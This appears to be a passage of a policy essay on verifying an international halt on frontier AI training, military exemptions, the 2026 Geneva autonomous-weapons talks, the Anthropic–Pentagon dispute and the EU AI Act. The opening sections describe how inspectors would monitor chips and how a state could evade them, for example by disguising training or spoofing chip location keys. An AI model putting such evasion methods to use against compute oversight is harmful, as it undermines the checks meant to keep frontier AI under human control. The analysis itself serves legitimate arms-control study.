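At a declared site, inspectors could count the chips, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. They could start within a year if governments let them in. But they would have to monitor the site continuously. Monthly visits would be almost useless, since a data centre with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours at the efficiency assumed above.

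Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are computing, and under a halt people could still use them to run existing models. Inspectors could measure the chips' power use, which differs between training a model and running one. But an operator might disguise training by slowing it by about 20 per cent, a delay that would matter little to a state.

As a stronger check, the operator could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample in another data centre and compare the results. In principle, the inspectors would learn only whether the log was true. But the operator would have to hand over code and model weights, and Scher and Thiergart warn that building a data centre both sides trust with such secrets could take years of joint work.

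Limiting the connections between chips is simpler. Chips exchange far more data when they are used together to train a model than when they are used to answer questions in text. Inspectors could divide them into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else, and use cameras to make sure nobody adds a cable. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and nobody has to see the code. The limits could hinder permitted work with images or video, and a training method that needs less communication would evade them. They also suit a high cap much better than a low one, because a single group of 128 chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in seven to eight months without using the slow links.

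Devices on the chips might eventually replace some of these visits. A chip can reply to signals from several servers, and the delays in its replies show roughly where it is. A secret digital key identifies the chip, so a state that extracted the key could make another computer reply from the declared location. Other devices could record what a chip does or control which other chips it works with.

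None of this was ready in 2024. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough and expected better ones to take at least two years. Engineers could instead seal each chip in a box with a second processor to monitor it. This device would be designed to destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the box. The boxes would take one or two years to develop and another year to make and install. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on such devices and still expected them to take two to five years. Each government would also need to be confident that the other hadn't built a secret weakness into the design.

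People may notice violations that cameras miss. An engineer could report a hidden site or a forbidden experiment, and inspectors could interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Governments could also begin this within a year, by promising asylum to whistleblowers and giving them a safe way to report. But a state can threaten its researchers or choose loyal ones, and the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years despite its size.

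Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology. But they consider it difficult to rule out large training runs. Based on the calculations above, their optimism seems better justified for a cap near 10²⁶ than for one at 10²⁴.

Imperfect verification can still change a government's choice. In the earlier worked example, a government that put the danger of catastrophe at 20 per cent had to be only a little over 40 per cent sure that its rival would stop. But someone also has to act when inspectors find a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, claims that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP 2026). The treaty on intermediate-range missiles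 did last through years of Russian violations. A 100-day training run would leave much less time to hesitate.

### What inspectors learn about an army

Protecting military secrets gives armed forces a further reason to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspection open enough to catch cheating may also expose such secrets. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. The first state can stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites, or it can let inspectors in. Inspectors are more likely to detect cheating, but what they learn may help the rival in a war.

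Coe and Vaynman first work out when spies and satellites are enough. If one leaves out the discount they apply to future payoffs, a deal is possible when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt. *S* is the most the first state can get from the deal for complying. *G* is how much better off that state would be with the new weapons than if its rival caught it, and *k* is the cost of trying. The left side is what the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

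Suppose λ is 10 per cent, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. Cheating then brings an expected gain of 4, and the deal holds only if the rival has at least a one-in-three chance of detecting each attempt. If its spies detect only one in five attempts, the two states need inspectors. But the inspectors may learn so much that their own government would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. If no level of openness lets the rival catch cheating while keeping the inspected state safe, the two states can't make a deal.

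AI may be a harder case than Coe and Vaynman's model allows for. They assume that the rival finds out at once when an attempt succeeds, but a state could train a better AI system and use it secretly for spying. If success stayed hidden, the chance of detection in the example would have to be 40 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman's historical cases suggest that states resist inspections that would reveal too much to a rival. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it had nothing to hide but expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Iraq's refusals kept other governments suspicious and contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because they would have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships,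 which spies could count. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that states do sometimes accept intensive verification with a rival they expect to cheat, when a new leader or social unrest makes the future less certain.

A halt is harder to check for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the civilian economy use them.

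| | Narrow use | Use almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely mostly on watching from outside |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner a "dead zone". Inspectors there would need to look closely to recognise a violation, but a close look would reveal too much about everything else. General AI models seem to belong there, since an army and a bank can use the same model to write their reports.

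A cap on training compute is easier to check, in one respect, than a ban on military AI alone. It forbids a large training run whether an army or a bank wants the model, so inspectors only have to recognise training and measure it, without working out who the model is for. But inspections could still expose secrets, because the same data centre may also be running an intelligence agency's models. Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learned less about the rest of the army.

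### Inspecting or exempting military data centres

The draft treaty covers military data centres but would allow more automatic checks and fewer visits by foreigners at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armies may not want any monitoring, and that other members may think the special treatment unfair.

An army might tolerate inspectors who checked only how many chips it had and how they were connected. Under the 1987 missile agreement, inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories but could not enter the factories. An army that only runs existing models could accept slow links between its chips without showing anyone what it uses the models for. But a rival would learn even from a count how much AI the army can use and where to aim. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in fewer places partly because other states could then disable them more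 easily if their owner broke the treaty. A general who relies on those chips in wartime would probably see that as a reason to refuse.

The chips' work is far more sensitive. If the NSA uses a model to look for holes in Chinese networks, an inspector who could read the results would know which holes to close. Retraining would be especially awkward. If an army wanted to train a model on its intelligence reports using more than 10²² FLOP, which 29 chips could supply in ten days, the draft would require it to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all the code and data. It would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The looser rules for sensitive sites don't clearly relax these requirements. It is hard to imagine either country's army agreeing, so military retraining would probably have to stay small or use unclassified data.

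Governments could avoid the dispute by exempting military data centres, but the exemption could easily undo the halt. An exempt site with 3,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about ten days. A run of 10²⁶ would take it more than two and a half years, so a high cap could still work with an exemption of that size until better algorithms reduced the computation needed. No cap would work if an exempt site had 100,000 chips, because it could finish a run of 10²⁶ in a month.

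An unlimited exemption would also attract civilian work. A company that could no longer train its next model in its own data centre could do so at a military site under a defence contract. Each government would have to assume that its rival was doing this, so neither would have much reason to keep observing the halt. The exemption would also do nothing to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

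A small exemption is more plausible if the chip records are good. Inspectors who tracked every chip from the factory would know how many had gone to exempt sites without entering those sites. The two governments could limit the exempt chips to a number too small for a serious training run, and their armies could use monitored data centres for anything larger. Scher and Thiergart recommend a similar separation, with AI chips kept out of sensitive military sites from the start. The Pentagon already uses OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so this would be less of a change than it sounds. For its most secret work, however, it would presumably insist on data centres that no Chinese inspector could enter.

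## Whether limits on use hold against military pressure

An army that won't let inspectors see what its chips are doing may not want outsiders to restrict how it uses AI either. This is a problem for the view that governments can't halt AI but can regulate its use, because if fear of a rival is strong enough to prevent a halt, it might also prevent limits on military use.

Supporters of limits reply that these take less away from an army than a halt would. An army that must keep a person involved in each attack can still have the newest models and use them for nearly everything else. If governments decide by how much military capability they would lose, they are likely to accept limits that take away little and resist those that take away a lot.

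But a limit can become harder to keep. An army loses little by having an operator approve each drone strike while the drone has a radio link. If the enemy jams the link, the drone must either choose a target itself or give up the attack, so keeping the rule means losing an attack the army may badly want. Other limits stay easy to keep and could still do a lot of good. An army gives up little by keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because people already make that decision without it.

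### A treaty conference in Geneva

In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a five-day review conference, where they had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Their expert group had adopted its text on these weapons in September. Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a human giving the final order to fire, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). In October, a larger group of 163 states had called at the UN General Assembly for negotiations on an instrument, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports.

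The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block any decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegates carried on informally to get round its veto. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Supporters of a treaty weakened their own proposal to win over Moscow and Washington. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the stages from the point of view of someone who wanted a treaty:

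- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday afternoon the plan was for a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed to know what that was.
- At about two on Saturday morning, it was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

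The conference adopted the last version. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the countries that had wanted more feared leaving with nothing. Experts now have until 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The convention's members will again decide by consensus, so Russia and the United States each keep a veto.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of reporting by the Guardian, adds France and Germany, though in Stanciuc's account France wanted a document with some binding parts. Antena 3 also lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. But China has argued for a very narrow definition of autonomous weapons, so a protocol on its terms might not require its army to give up anything.

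The conference therefore set no new limit, so its outcome cannot show whether limits hold under military pressure. The laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, each state still polices its own forces, and the decision has not required those forces to give up anything.

The dispute over "negotiate" is more revealing because accepting the word wouldn't have required Russia to give up a single drone, since Russia could have vetoed the resulting treaty as well. Yet its chief delegate reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. A government may reject a limit that doesn't yet constrain it to avoid pressure to accept one that would.

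### Anthropic's two conditions

A company that sells AI can impose limits on its customers without the consent of 128 governments. The Pentagon tried to end this practice in its AI strategy of January 2026. It told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of company rules that might restrict lawful military applications. It also judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

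Anthropic already had its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its original restrictions ran to 25 pages, but it eventually cut them to two conditions, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Hindustan Times. The military could not use its products for domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The second condition was stricter than American policy, since the Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. Anthropic argued that AI models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon answered that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action, according to Reuters' *US judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting in AI safety dispute*.

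Neither side backed down. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Officials normally reserve that label for suppliers with ties to a foreign adversary. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide its technology, which would have treated the company as essential.

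In mid-July the Air Force told several of the biggest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later the contractors learned that they didn't have to do so immediately, although the guidance could change again depending on court rulings.

Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the designation under the first law. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it. But she also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

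On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law is about what an "adversary" might do to a military system, while the second covers "any person". The majority could therefore accept that Anthropic meant well and still rule against it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority pointed to researchers at one agency whose questions Claude wouldn't answer, and to a possible operation that Anthropic said would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

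Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed similar rulings before. Meanwhile the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products. (Emil Michael, its technology chief, was more guarded on 20 November. Asked whether it used Claude at all, he ruled out "war activities", which may leave room for the NSA's tests of Mythos.)

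Anthropic kept both conditions and lost the Pentagon as a customer, so the conditions still applied to Claude but did little to restrain the military. OpenAI signed an agreement on the day of the ban, xAI had signed in February, and Google and Microsoft followed a few months later, according to NDTV's *In Setback For Anthropic, US Court Refuses To Overturn Pentagon Ban*. A different kind of limit remained after the change of suppliers, because OpenAI's cloud-only contract keeps its models out of the weapons themselves. A model in the cloud could still choose targets for a drone with a working link.

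Anthropic could enforce its conditions by ending the contract or by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. The appeals court counted the second ability against Anthropic. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By that reasoning, the better a supplier can enforce a limit, the stronger the government's case for excluding it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

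Anthropic lost its military contracts in the dispute, and it estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars. The company could afford the loss. Engadget's *Judge rules that the Pentagon's Anthropic ban was 'illegal and baseless'* reports that its quarterly revenue had reached a record $11.5 billion by August, 14 times that of the same quarter a year earlier. A small firm that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in. The dispute also hurt the Pentagon, which had to move its classified work to other suppliers in a hurry.

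It is harder to say how much the two conditions restricted the Pentagon while it was still using Claude. According to court filings, the military used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. It also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war, even after the talks had collapsed. The conditions evidently left the military able to do a great deal with Claude. In November, however, Michael complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the interview). Those limits would be much stricter, but he may have been describing the company's standard terms and not its final offer.

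If there were only two conditions, the quarrel seems to be more about who decides than about lost capability. Michael welcomed the September ruling because "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". A government can hold that view and still accept the same limits from its own legislature. The Pentagon can avoid a supplier's limits by switching suppliers, but it can't avoid limits set by Congress that way. Senator Slotkin's bill would test this, as would two bills that Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI. Congress had not passed Kelly's bills by late November, according to Frudd.

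### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union avoided such a confrontation by exempting from its AI Act any AI system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies.

The Act's preamble gives two reasons. Under the EU's treaties, national security is the responsibility of each member state, and lawmakers considered international law a more appropriate framework for AI in war. The first reason is a real constraint on what the EU can do, so the exemption doesn't by itself show that generals got their way. The second is only as good as the international law behind it, and the Geneva conference added none. (The Council of Europe, a separate and larger organisation, also left national defence out of its 2024 convention on AI.)

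The Act's military exemption covers only systems sold or used exclusively for military purposes. A general model sold to both banks and armies must therefore meet the Act's requirements, but an army can still use it, modified or not, in ways that the Act would forbid or restrict for a civilian customer. An image recogniser built only for a tank-hunting drone is exempt. If a police force later uses it to search a crowd, the Act applies, and the police have to make sure it complies.

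Civilian rules can therefore reach an army indirectly. An army that buys one of the most capable general models gets one that has been through the Act's safety tests. A company could try to avoid the rules by training a model only for armies, but few would turn away civilian customers after paying for a frontier training run. It is also unclear whether such a model would be exempt, because the exemption refers to "AI systems" and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately.

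The EU's AI Act places no direct limits on armed forces, so we can't learn from it whether such limits hold under military pressure. Although the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, no EU regulator has the power to penalise an army for a drone strike. Leaving armed forces out probably made the Act easier to pass.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

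The two leading AI powers have gone a little further, at least in conversation. On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI" is the administration's term for AI.) He described the understanding more narrowly in the same interview, saying that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

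The first version would cover a drone that attacks a single tank, while the second would probably cover only something like the start of an invasion or a missile campaign.

None of the written statements released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, did issue a joint declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had already made a narrower promise, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, so each side knew what the other had said.

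It is too early to say whether the understanding will hold. Nobody can enforce it, because it has no agreed wording and an outsider usually can't see whether a person approved an attack. The narrow version asks both governments to give up very little, since neither has shown any wish to let a machine start a war. If states keep the limits that require little sacrifice, this one should survive, at least in peacetime. But according to Antena 3, American diplomats in Geneva mentioned the two leaders' discussion of human control of autonomous weapons and still held back from a binding treaty.

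War would strain the broad version much more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations if there are no clear limits on which decisions people must make themselves.

American forces have the same incentive. They hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the 2026 war, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once and officers choose some targets long in advance, so this pace doesn't show that nobody checked. But at that pace a person could be "involved" in every strike, as the limit requires, without having time to judge any of them properly.

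### The same failure, or an early stage

A pessimist can conclude that limits on use fail for the same reason as a halt. Several of the states that resisted binding rules in Geneva are investing heavily in AI weapons without waiting for the talks to finish. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, weeks before American diplomats asked for five more years of discussion. Delay also makes a ban harder, because armies come to depend on the weapons. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking for the fourteenth year in a row.

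The argument that governments will accept limits that burden them little doesn't fully answer the pessimist. Russia rejected a word it could have accepted without giving anything up, and the Pentagon rejected two conditions that had apparently been little burden. Both seem to have objected to being bound by someone else. If so, making a limit less burdensome won't always make it acceptable. But this is an even bigger problem for a halt, which would give foreign inspectors a say in what a country may build.

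The optimistic view is that weapons law usually starts like this. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the Geneva mandate a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports. The convention's 1980 rules on mines were weak, and a complete ban took 17 years and a separate treaty. In 2008 states went outside the convention again to ban cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. A hundred willing governments could write a treaty on AI weapons without Russia's consent, and Løvold thinks that states serious about the issue will now have to go outside the convention too.

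Such a treaty would mostly bind the armies that people worry about less. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the treaties on mines or cluster munitions. A treaty can influence countries that never join it, as when the United States limited mines for some years, but those limits didn't last. It is also too late for an early ban like the one on blinding lasers, because armies already use drones that can choose their own targets.

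The optimistic view is also a reason for caution about calling a halt impossible. If a decade of weak texts can be the start of a law on autonomous weapons, the lack of an American or Chinese offer to stop training frontier models doesn't prove that there will never be one.

The two policies need different amounts of agreement, though. A limit on use does some good wherever an army obeys it. If French drones are forbidden to attack a school bus, the children are safer from French drones whatever Russia does with its own. A halt to frontier AI development achieves much less unless every state that could train the next model takes part. Slow and partial agreement may therefore be worth having for weapons but far too little for a halt, especially one meant to prevent a permanent loss of control.
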